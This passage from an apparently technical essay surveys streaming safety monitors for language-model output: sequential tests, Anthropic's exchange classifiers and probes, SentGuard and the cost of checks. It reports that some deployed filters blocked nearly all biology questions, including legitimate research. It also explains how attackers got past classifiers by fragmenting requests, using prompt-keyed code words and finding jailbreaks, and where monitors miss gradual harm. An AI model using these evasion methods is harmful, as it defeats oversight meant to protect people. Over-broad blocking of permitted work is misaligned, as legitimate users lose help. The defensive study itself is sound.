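CUSUM has a different guarantee, in which the threshold controls the average distance between false alarms. If each score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one sentence, a plain total of independent scores is log Mₜ. CUSUM also keeps the total from falling below zero, so negative evidence from earlier harmless text doesn't build up. This makes it react faster to harm that starts late, but on endless harmless text it will eventually raise a false alarm.

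The scores of 0.5 and −0.5 are the correct log ratios if about 62% of sentences look suspicious in harmful text and 38% do in harmless text. At those rates, with independent sentences and an alarm threshold of 4, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every 520 sentences on average and takes an average of 26 sentences to detect a change to harmful text.

Both guarantees depend on the probabilities being right. Multiplying the ratios of individual sentences is correct only if the sentences are independent of each other, both in safe responses and in harmful ones. Suppose each of five sentences about the librarian's yellow Citroën is twice as likely in a harmful response as in a safe one. Multiplying gives 2⁵ = 32, enough to trigger an alarm set at 20. But if the last four only repeat the first, the five together are still only about twice as likely in a harmful response. A correct test would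 calculate each sentence's ratio from its probabilities given the sentences before it.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the general case, in which a monitor computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm the first time it exceeds a limit. According to Xie, the relevant change is often in the distribution of the next score given the past scores. Xie also warns that guarantees based on interchangeable examples are hard to justify after deployment, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers update their models. The article is about streams of whole interactions and reports no experiments, but the same conditions apply to sentences within a response.

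*E-valuator* (2025) builds a practical monitor from the ratio. At each step, it estimates the ratio with a classifier trained on complete score histories, so it doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The exact guarantee applies only to the true ratio, so a second version sets the alarm level from the highest ratios reached in a separate set of successful runs. Its limit on false alarms holds with a chosen high probability over the draw of those runs.

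### A single threshold against a sequential test

The July 2026 study *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* examined whether this added complexity is worthwhile. Its simple monitor receives a safety score from another model at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. This is the maximum rule with the sign of the score reversed.

The researchers chose λ with risk control, a way of setting a threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate stays within a limit. For n safe responses and a false-alarm limit ε, the simplest version takes the highest λ for which

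(n / (n + 1)) × (share of the n responses flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 999 safe responses and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold may flag at most 49 of those responses. Its false-alarm rate on new responses is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of labelled examples. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with high probability for the particular set drawn.

This procedure treats each complete response as one example, so it doesn't need any assumption about how sentences within a response depend on each other. A response counts as flagged if any step triggers an alarm, so the calculation includes the effect of length. But the labelled responses and the new ones must come from the same distribution, so a threshold set on 400-word answers carries no guarantee for 20,000-word answers.

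The researchers compared both versions with two versions of the *E-valuator* monitor on three kinds of data:

- **Mathematics:** step-by-step solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and from a small Mistral model, which solved 26%. Another model scored the correctness of each step.
- **Red teaming:** conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. Llama Guard scored the conversation after each turn.
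- **FineHarm:** single responses from Li and colleagues' dataset, scored token by token with their SCM.

Only the version of *E-valuator* that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false alarm limit. It did so on Mistral's solutions, at limits of 5% and 10%, presumably because its estimated ratios were inaccurate. On mathematics, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions than the simplest threshold monitor in some settings, but they took longer. The threshold monitors flagged the wrong solutions they caught after about half the steps, and they were also faster than the sequential tests on the two sets of harmful text.

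The share of harmful cases caught depended more on the scores than on the rule. On FineHarm, where the scoring model had been trained on the same dataset, the threshold monitors caught nearly all harmful cases. On the red-teaming conversations, every monitor caught less than 80%. In a separate test on mathematics, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used external scores. When they used Mistral's own token probabilities instead, they caught about half, with a false alarm rate near 30%.

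These results are a good reason to start with a single, well-calibrated threshold, but they are weaker evidence about harm that builds up slowly. FineHarm's harmful responses contain many plainly harmful sentences, so a rule based on the highest score has many strong signals to detect. On the red-teaming data, where the scores were less informative, the second *E-valuator* version caught the most cases. The researchers acknowledge that their single threshold ignores how scores change over time, and those changes may be the useful evidence when no single score is high.

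### How quickly accumulated evidence can raise an alarm

The best measurements of delay concern a different kind of error. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied how many tokens pass between the start of a false statement and the alarm. Mathematicians have worked out the shortest delay that any detector can achieve. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least about

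ln γ / D,

where γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per token that the text has changed. CUSUM reaches this limit if its scores are the true log-likelihood ratios.

In Itkin's data, D was about 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer would only double the limit, because it grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Real detectors were far slower when Itkin tested them on 2,700 responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination.

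| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Most of the gain came from better scores. Replacing the linear scores with nonlinear ones cut the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear scores cut it by another 4.5. The delays in the table leave out the onsets that each detector missed. When Itkin counted a miss as the longest possible delay, the average delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Even these delays come with a false alarm every 100 tokens, and a typical response in the data had only about 120 tokens, so interrupting users at every alarm would drive them away.

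The theory also accounted poorly for dependence between scores. The recurrent network's scores for neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The actual delay was 11.5 tokens, but a formula that treated the scores as independent predicted 5.9, and a standard correction for dependence predicted about 126. An operator would do better to set a threshold using complete, realistic responses than using either formula.

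The hallucination results may overstate how well adding up evidence would work for detecting gradual harm. The theory assumes the text switches from one distribution to another at a definite point, as it roughly does when a model starts making something up. The librarian's profile has no such point, and most of the text between its facts is ordinary.

### When the parts give no signal

The value of D also shows the limit of adding up scores. If suspicious sentences make up 62% of harmful text and 38% of harmless text, CUSUM needs about 26 sentences on average to detect the harm, as calculated above. If the shares are 52% and 48%, a CUSUM tuned to have about the same distance between false alarms needs about 200. If the shares are equal, the alarm comes by chance after about 520 sentences in either kind of text. More text or a better way of adding up the scores can't help then, because every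 log ratio is zero.

When harm is cumulative, each sentence often carries almost no evidence on its own. A sentence saying that someone drives a yellow Citroën is about as common in a car club's magazine as in a stalker's file. If a monitor scores such sentences one at a time, adding up the scores reveals almost nothing, so it has to read the sentences together.

If a monitor scores the entire prefix after each sentence, adding up those scores would be a mistake, because one alarming sentence on the first page would raise the score of every later prefix and be counted again each time. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) separates a step's score, which estimates what that step adds, from a prefix's score, which describes the state of the reasoning so far and may rise or fall. A prefix score that can fall suits reasoning, where a later step can correct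 an earlier one. But after a harmful disclosure, the reader keeps the information even if the next page is harmless. HaloGuard 2.0 accounts for this by keeping a response flagged once its rule has fired.

Pramod and colleagues directly compared reading messages separately with reading them together. Two of their monitors rated the agent's current action, but one saw only the current message and the other saw the whole conversation so far. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

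| What the monitor read | Decomposition attacks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 78% | 82% |
| Whole conversation so far | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Quotes selected from the conversation | 93% | Nearly 100% |

The first two rows show a clear benefit from context. They don't show that reading messages together works better than summing their scores, because all three monitors raised an alarm at the first high score and the researchers didn't test CUSUM. The monitor of single messages also caught 78% of decomposition attacks, so most of these runs contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. Context might help more in runs where no single message looks suspicious.

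In the third row, one model call selected quotes from the conversation and a second call rated only those quotes. Recall was almost as high as when rating the whole conversation, so a short extract can preserve most of the evidence. However, the first call still had to reread the whole conversation each time, so this method does not solve the problem of long texts.

### Keeping a written summary

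A monitor can avoid rereading earlier chunks by keeping a short running summary. It updates the summary after each chunk and uses it to judge the next one. Two studies have used summaries to monitor computer-use agents, whose screenshots quickly fill a monitor's input.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a summariser describes each action and its visible effect in a few words. The guard reads these descriptions instead of the earlier screenshots, which take a lot of compute to process and are hard for current models to interpret. The summariser runs while the agent continues, so it doesn't delay the check.

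*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested hierarchical monitoring, in which the monitor summarises individual interactions and then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet as monitors, this detected more misuse than having the monitor read the agent's reasoning along with its actions. The gain was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet, the newer model, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old. The gain may also be smaller for prose, because screenshots contain a lot of irrelevant detail that a summary can remove.

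For the librarian's profile, the record could be a checklist. A guard reads the 6,000-word history of her town in 1,024-word chunks and notes any item from the ten-item rubric that it finds about the same person. Each chunk contains one of the six facts, so the list reaches five items after the fifth chunk, at word 5,120. CUSUM would have nothing to add up if the guard scored every chunk as harmless, but the checklist would still work because the guard records what each chunk reveals about someone, even when the chunk is harmless.

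The drawback is that someone has to write the rubric in advance. A free-form summary needs no rubric, but the summariser has to choose what to keep before the purpose of the text is clear. If it is told to record anything suspicious, it will probably leave out the yellow Citroën, and the guard that reads the summary will have no record of the car.

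## Reading the response together with its prompt

A guard can track a response carefully and still miss harm, because the information needed to recognize it may be in the prompt. Suppose someone asks a model to write about a librarian in an agreed code, with "the heron" for her, "the pond" for the library and "the nest" for her home. The model replies that on Thursdays the heron stays at the pond until eight, then follows the river to its nest beside the old mill. The response alone seems to describe a bird's habits, but anyone who has also read the prompt can tell when the librarian leaves work, which way she goes and where she lives.

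The prompt gives nobody a means of following her either, since it contains only a request and a list of substitutions. If x is the prompt and o is the response, then

A(x) = 0, A(o) = 0 and A(x, o) = 1.

This meets the condition for cumulative harm, and one of the parts is in the prompt. It is probably the easiest kind of cumulative harm to catch, because the monitor can look for the missing part in the prompt, and once it has that part, a single sentence reveals the harm. A monitor usually can't check what a reader already knows, but the user wrote the prompt, so the monitor can at least assume the user knows what it contains.

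### Two gaps in the earlier system

Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for the prompt and another for the output alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026 by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, describes two ways attackers got past that arrangement. Some attackers broke a harmful request into fragments, scattered them through harmless material and had the model reassemble them, so the input classifier never received the request in one piece. Others had the model disguise its answer. Some disguises can be recognised from the output alone, but others, like the heron, make sense only when read with the prompt.

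Both methods make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly. Under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output, it answered 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive a poor answer. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less. Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, so the figures don't measure how much a code of substitute words would reduce accuracy. The reduction might be very small, since the model only has to swap a few nouns.

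### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt. It evaluates the prompt first, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model writes. The classifier saves its computations for text it has already read, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

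Reading the prompt and response together should help detect attacks that are split into fragments, as well as those that are disguised. The researchers noticed that a fragmented attack often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the model reassembled the pieces in a way that looked like a cipher.

The researchers took a classifier they had already trained to judge prompts, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the response as well, with no special training. This classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the new system needed about 50% more computation. They set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

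They then paid people to attack both systems. Each attacker had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models graded the answers with rubrics based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the rubric's criteria as the unguarded model's answer did. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

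Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. The rate fell by slightly more than half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally robust and every query had the same chance of success, attackers would find two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

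The exchange classifier also took longer to break, according to the attackers' own reports. Four attacks on the old system worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

### Two classifiers in sequence

To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second, which was a version of the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and about three times as large. The first classifier could only escalate a conversation, not refuse it, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

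If reading one conversation costs the second classifier 1 unit, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

The cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from updating the second classifier and improving the engineering around it, since the updated classifier already used three times less computation on its own. The first classifier accounts for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it reads everything, so any large further saving had to come from there.

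Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone. None of the five worked on all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### A probe in place of the first classifier

An activation probe uses much less compute as a first stage. In 2025, Anthropic reported that screening inputs with a probe could cut the compute a cascade uses more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Cunningham and colleagues later adapted the idea to responses in progress.

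Their probe is linear and reads the activations from every layer of the monitored model. Let ψₜ be the list of all those activations at token t. The probe multiplies them by learned weights w, adds a constant b and averages the result over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/M) Σₖ (w · ψₜ₋ₖ + b), for k = 0, …, M − 1.

A score above zero means that harm is more likely than not, according to the probe. The researchers averaged scores over windows of M = 16 tokens; much shorter and much longer windows performed worse. If one stray token scores 20 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −0.6, so a single high score isn't enough to indicate harm. Sixteen tokens that all score 3 average 3, which does indicate harm. In use, the probe takes an exponential average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

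The training loss deals with the problem of the misleading final label. Each training example has one label, y, for the whole exchange, and the loss is

L = Σₜ aₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ/τ).

Here σ converts a score to a probability, and BCE is the same penalty for wrong predictions that Sharma and colleagues used. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

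Suppose the probe scores a harmful response −5 at each of the 100 positions in its harmless opening, and 5 at each of the 20 positions in the harmful passage that follows. A developer would want these scores. But because the whole response is labelled "harmful", ordinary training would penalise the probe heavily at each of the 100 positions where it correctly found no harm. With the new weights, the opening has only about 0.02% of the total weight, so its low scores add almost nothing to the penalty.

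The second row of the table uses the same scores for an entirely harmless response in which the probe wrongly reacted to 20 positions.

| Response | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | 4.2 | 0.008 |
| Harmless, but 20 positions score 5 | 0.8 | 5.0 |

With equal weights, the correct scores have a larger loss than the false alarm. The new weights reverse this and give the false alarm a much larger loss. This suits a monitor that can stop a response, because one confident mistake is enough to interrupt the user, even if the monitor scored the other tokens well.

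The loss requires the probe to give a high score somewhere in each harmful exchange and nowhere in a harmless one, without specifying where the harm begins. If the probe gives a high score to an opening that also appears in harmless exchanges, the loss rises, so training pushes the probe towards text that occurs only in harmful ones. In principle this suits the librarian's profile, because the probe could score the first four facts low and only the fifth high, if its training included similar examples.

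Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they hadn't used in training. With thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small classifier from the first stage of the cascade and almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. It did worse without the averaging, without the weighted loss, or when it read fewer layers. The weighted loss also worked better than training on the highest prediction so far, a method that Sharma and colleagues found useful in 2025. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

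### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation it reads. The researchers give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which the cost per token is

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

A separate classifier has to run a whole language model on the same token, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion operations for a small model with 4 billion parameters. The probe therefore needs about 21,000 times less computation. The activations it uses already reflect the prompt as well as the response so far, so a probe on the output is an exchange classifier without having to process any extra text.

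The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers. On attacks, its scores correlated less with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's caught more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the two separate classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which somewhat overstates the averages' performance. However, equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

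### The final system

In the final system, a probe reads every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the final score is

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

The probe's score therefore still carries slightly more than half the weight in the verdict on a case it has escalated. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares this system with the three earlier ones. Computation is relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

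| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Share of real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the first cascade. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues had reported an extra 23.7% for their system.

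The improvement in refusals is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the older system. But their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any correct flags, so it isn't exactly a false-positive rate.

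Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. One success in 198,000 queries is too few to rank this system against the other two that read whole exchanges. The three systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems had been equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the three would have occurred about one time in twenty. The campaigns differed, but some of the differences should have helped the later attackers. For the two cascades, Anthropic offered larger rewards and let attackers see earlier questions and their rubrics. This is fairly good evidence that reading the prompt and response together helps, but little evidence about which of the three systems is the most robust.

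### Tests of whole responses

These experiments come closer to measuring gradual harm than most tests of streaming monitors, because the researchers graded complete responses. They used rubrics listing the information a dangerous answer would contain, like the ten-item rubric for the librarian's profile, and scored each response by how much of that information it supplied. A response could therefore count as harmful even if no single sentence met many of the criteria.

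The grading of the monitor was more lenient. In the test on 7,000 exchanges, a flag at any point during the response counted as a successful defence. A response that revealed nine of ten dangerous details before the classifier flagged it was graded the same as one stopped at the first word. The researchers acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. Ignoring the timing of the flag is a serious omission for gradual harm, because the damage increases as the evidence accumulates.

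The researchers also cut the exchanges in that test to at most 20,000 tokens. That is long for a chat but shorter than the texts in which other monitors have missed harmful passages. Reading the prompt along with the response makes length a bigger problem, since a user can paste in a whole codebase. Anthropic's probe averages over a few tokens, so it should be less vulnerable to dilution than the linear Gemini probe that averaged over the whole text, but this test can't confirm that for much longer exchanges.

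The subject matter also limits what the results show. A detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons probably contains many sentences that a trained classifier would flag. The system could therefore have caught such answers by reading their worst passages with the prompt, without combining evidence from different parts of the response. Testing whether it can combine that evidence would require responses whose parts each pass the classifier, and the attackers had no reason to produce those in particular.

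The classifier can also rely too heavily on the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate flags that the prompt alone would have triggered from flags that depended on the response. The classifier started as a prompt classifier, so it may often have based its flags mostly on the request. That would work well for the heron example, because the prompt contains the key. It wouldn't help if someone asked for a friendly portrait of a local librarian and the model assembled the profile by itself.

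### Changes to the deployed system in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic extended the design to computer security for Claude Fable 5. The system card describes the same two stages: a probe checks all traffic, then a classifier runs and the system combines the two outputs. This time Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

The card includes two pieces of evidence about harm that emerges over time. The first is a test in which an agent had up to 300 turns to build a working attack on known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The request was openly for an attack from the start, so the delay suggests that in many cases the classifiers responded to what the agent did and not only to the request.

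The other comes from 10a Labs, a testing company that spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. The company failed, and reported that the classifiers reacted not only to risky keywords but also to the wider pattern of the operation once enough of its pieces appeared together. A monitor of cumulative harm needs to do this, but the evidence is one tester's observation on one task, without a measured rate.

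The UK AI Security Institute had more success. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get an agent to take several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. In this case at least, the safeguards worked better against complete long tasks than against single questions.

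Anthropic also made its safeguards much broader, adding classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to a less capable Opus model and the user receives a notice, whereas previously the conversation ended. False alarms therefore disrupt users less, which makes a lower threshold for flagging easier to accept.

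Anthropic used that freedom to set the boundary so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. It uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests that this boundary also catches, and says Fable 5 has a larger margin than earlier models. At launch the model blocked almost all questions about biology, so the 0.05% figure from the shadow deployment doesn't measure how often Fable 5 interrupted its users.

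In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block, adding more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, even though most people who ask about them have good reasons.

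Since then Anthropic has matched the breadth of the filters to each model's abilities. Claude Mythos 5.1 has broader biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, according to its September system card. Claude Opus 5.5 also has the broader set, which limits biology research that could be used for good or harm, according to Anthropic's (2026) summaries of the autumn models. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same filters as Opus 5.

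These methods don't help when the classifiers aren't running. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could defeat the safeguards as effectively as a jailbreak, and they treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. In a large example from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's contractors used its models for eleven months without the filters for chemical and biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

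Broad filters are one way around the problem of gradual harm. A classifier that blocks nearly everything about growing viruses doesn't have to work out when a series of harmless answers adds up to a dangerous one, because it blocks the first of them. But virologists then have to use a weaker model or apply for special access. Broad filters also work only where the dangerous combinations stay within a subject that an operator is willing to block. The librarian's profile draws on a staff page, a car club magazine and a choir's website, and no operator could block every subject that such a profile might touch.

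## When to check, when to release text, and what it costs

An operator who can't block a whole subject has to let the response begin, then decide how often to check it and how much to show in the meantime. The checking schedule is the set of points at which the monitor evaluates the text. The hold-back buffer is text the model has written but the system hasn't yet shown. The exposure window is the text a user has seen by the time the monitor acts. Kavumba and colleagues use the term for the danger of displaying text too early.

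### How much text to hold back

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. If the system holds back 20 tokens, the user sees everything 0.4 seconds later. Few people would notice, because the text still appears at its normal speed. Holding back 500 tokens would leave the user looking at an empty screen for 10 seconds, and holding back an entire 2,000-token response would leave them waiting for 40 seconds.

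The size of buffer an operator needs depends on how quickly the monitor can react. Let k be the number of tokens between checks, d the time one check takes in seconds, and v the model's speed in tokens per second. The guard may also have to read r tokens past the onset before it can recognise the harm. With a buffer of h tokens, the user sees at most about

k + v·d + r − h

tokens of harmful text, or none if the result is negative. With a check every 20 tokens that takes a tenth of a second, and a guard that recognises the harm at once, the user could see 25 harmful tokens without a buffer. A buffer of 25 tokens would hide them all, at a cost of half a second.

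An operator can reduce k and d by spending more on computing, but r depends mostly on the harm and the guard. For subtle harm, r may be far larger than any buffer users would tolerate.

### What frequent checks cost

Checking a 2,000-token response every 20 tokens takes 100 checks. If the guard rereads the response from the start each time, it processes

20 + 40 + … + 2,000 = 101,000 tokens.

If the monitor keeps its earlier computation, it processes each token of a 2,000-token response once, or 2,000 tokens in all. If it instead rereads the whole response every k tokens, it processes L(L + k)/(2k) tokens for a response of L tokens, which grows roughly with the square of the length. The longest response in the table is the limit for Claude Fable 5.1.

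| Length of response | Rereading every 20 tokens | Rereading every 200 tokens | Keeping earlier computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 101,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 |
| 20,000 tokens | 10 million | 1 million | 20,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 410 million | 41 million | 128,000 |

A guard can reuse its stored computation because the beginning of a response doesn't change as the rest arrives. Storing that computation takes memory, and the guard still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Reuse also requires control over how the guard runs. A business that sends text to someone else's guard over the internet may have to resend the whole prefix for every check, or send only the newest piece and lose the context. A probe avoids this problem because the monitored model has already processed the text.

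Frequent checks can be expensive even without rereading. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells checks under the name Bedrock Guardrails. Its *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistants stall mid-sentence because their checks exceed the service's limit on requests. By default, the service scans streamed output every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function takes 100 checks, compared with five at an interval of 1,000 characters. AWS bills each check in units of 1,000 characters, rounded up, and charges separately for each type of safeguard. Checking the function with three safeguards therefore uses 300 units at the default interval and 15 at the longer one.

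For long code, AWS recommends checking the user's request, the finished code and any file the assistant is about to save, instead of scanning continuously. It suggests skipping the model's intermediate reasoning. This schedule could help with cumulative harm, because the finished code can be checked as a whole and users don't need to receive it word by word. The benefit depends largely on how the developer runs the check. One of AWS's code examples submits the complete output in a single call, but another cuts each file into separate 1,000-character pieces, so no check covers more than one piece.

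### Checking one sentence at a time

*SentGuard*, published in June 2026, proposes a schedule between every token and the finished response. Its guard runs at the end of each sentence:

1. The model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. The guard reads the prompt and the response so far, including that sentence, while the model writes the next one.
3. If the guard finds the text safe, the system shows the sentence. Otherwise the response stops.

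The user therefore sees text about one sentence after the model generates it. Unlike a single token, a complete sentence gives the guard a full thought to evaluate. Checking less often also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

The researchers count commas as sentence endings, so their "sentences" average only about 10 tokens, and a 160-token response contains 16 on average. Their splitter makes no exception for decimals, abbreviations, web addresses or code, so it would cut "3.5" in two. As a result, some checks still fall in the middle of a thought.

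To train the guard, the researchers built a dataset, StreamSafe, of about 8,900 complete conversations. They had language models give both safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests, and added conversations from the public dataset Aegis 2.0. They then added partial copies, bringing the total to 61,500 examples. For each unsafe response, the dataset includes a marker at the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. Copies that stop before that sentence count as safe, while the complete response and copies that stop at that sentence or within the next two count as unsafe. The labels also include "uncertain", for text with warning signs but too little evidence, and cover eight categories of harm, including the disclosure of personal information.

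The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones. They tested it on StreamSafe and four other test sets, treating "uncertain" as an alarm. On average, the model caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point. This false-positive rate ranged from 4.49% on WildGuardTest to 15.20% on Safe-RLHF.

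WildGuardTest shows the largest advantage over other guards. The researchers ran every guard in the table on the same growing prefixes.

| Guard | Caught within two sentences | Caught within six sentences | Average sentence of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 94.4% | 2.6 | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, generative | 71.5% | 79.6% | 8.3 | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | 71.5% | 78.5% | 9.2 | 11.0% |
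| Llama Guard 3 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 11.3 | 14.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 52.8% | 67.3% | 13.2 | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 41.9% | 59.9% | 15.8 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 39.4% | 72.6% | 8.2 | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 29.4% | 47.8% | 18.2 | 6.5% |

SentGuard was much faster than the rest, and only the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged fewer safe responses. The average for the first alarm leaves out responses that a guard never flagged, so it makes the guards that missed the most look better than they are.

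Training on partial responses seems to account for much of the improvement. A version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of WildGuardTest's unsafe responses within two sentences. The researchers don't give that version's false-positive rate, so part of the improvement could come from flagging more responses overall, including safe ones.

"Within two sentences" means within about 20 tokens of the start of the response, not of the onset of harm. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard raised its first alarm after reading an average of 4.67% of the response. By then, like ProbGuard after ten tokens, it had little more than the request and the start of an answer. StreamSafe marks where the evidence of harm begins, so the researchers could have measured the delay from that point to each alarm, but they measured only from the start of the response. The results therefore show that SentGuard quickly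 catches responses that go wrong at the start, but provide little evidence about how it handles responses that go wrong much later.

### The delay from checking each sentence

The researchers estimated the delay by replaying responses of average length at different writing speeds, with each check taking 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for all 16 checks, the response finishes 576 milliseconds late. If it keeps writing during each check, only the last check delays the response, by 36 milliseconds. The delay stays at 36 milliseconds as long as the model takes longer to write a sentence than the guard takes to check one. For ten-token sentences, that holds up to about 280 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the delay rises to only about a tenth of a second.

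These figures describe when the response finishes. The first words also arrive later, because the system has to generate and check a complete sentence before showing it. At 50 tokens a second, that takes about a quarter of a second.

The simulation assumes every check takes 36 milliseconds, which is reasonable for a 160-token response. In a much longer response, the guard would have far more text to read by the end, and each check would take longer than the last unless the guard kept its earlier computation. The researchers also limited training inputs to 2,048 tokens. Their estimate doesn't show how well the method would keep up with a 20,000-token response or how accurate it would be.

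Stopping early also saves computation, since the model doesn't generate the rest of an unsafe response. The average saving ranged from 64 tokens on BeaverTails to 451 on WildGuardTest. On real traffic, where almost all responses are safe, the total saved would be small.

### What a buffer can't take back

A one-sentence buffer can hold back only one sentence at a time. That is enough if the sentence contains all the dangerous information, such as the librarian's address and the hours when she is alone.

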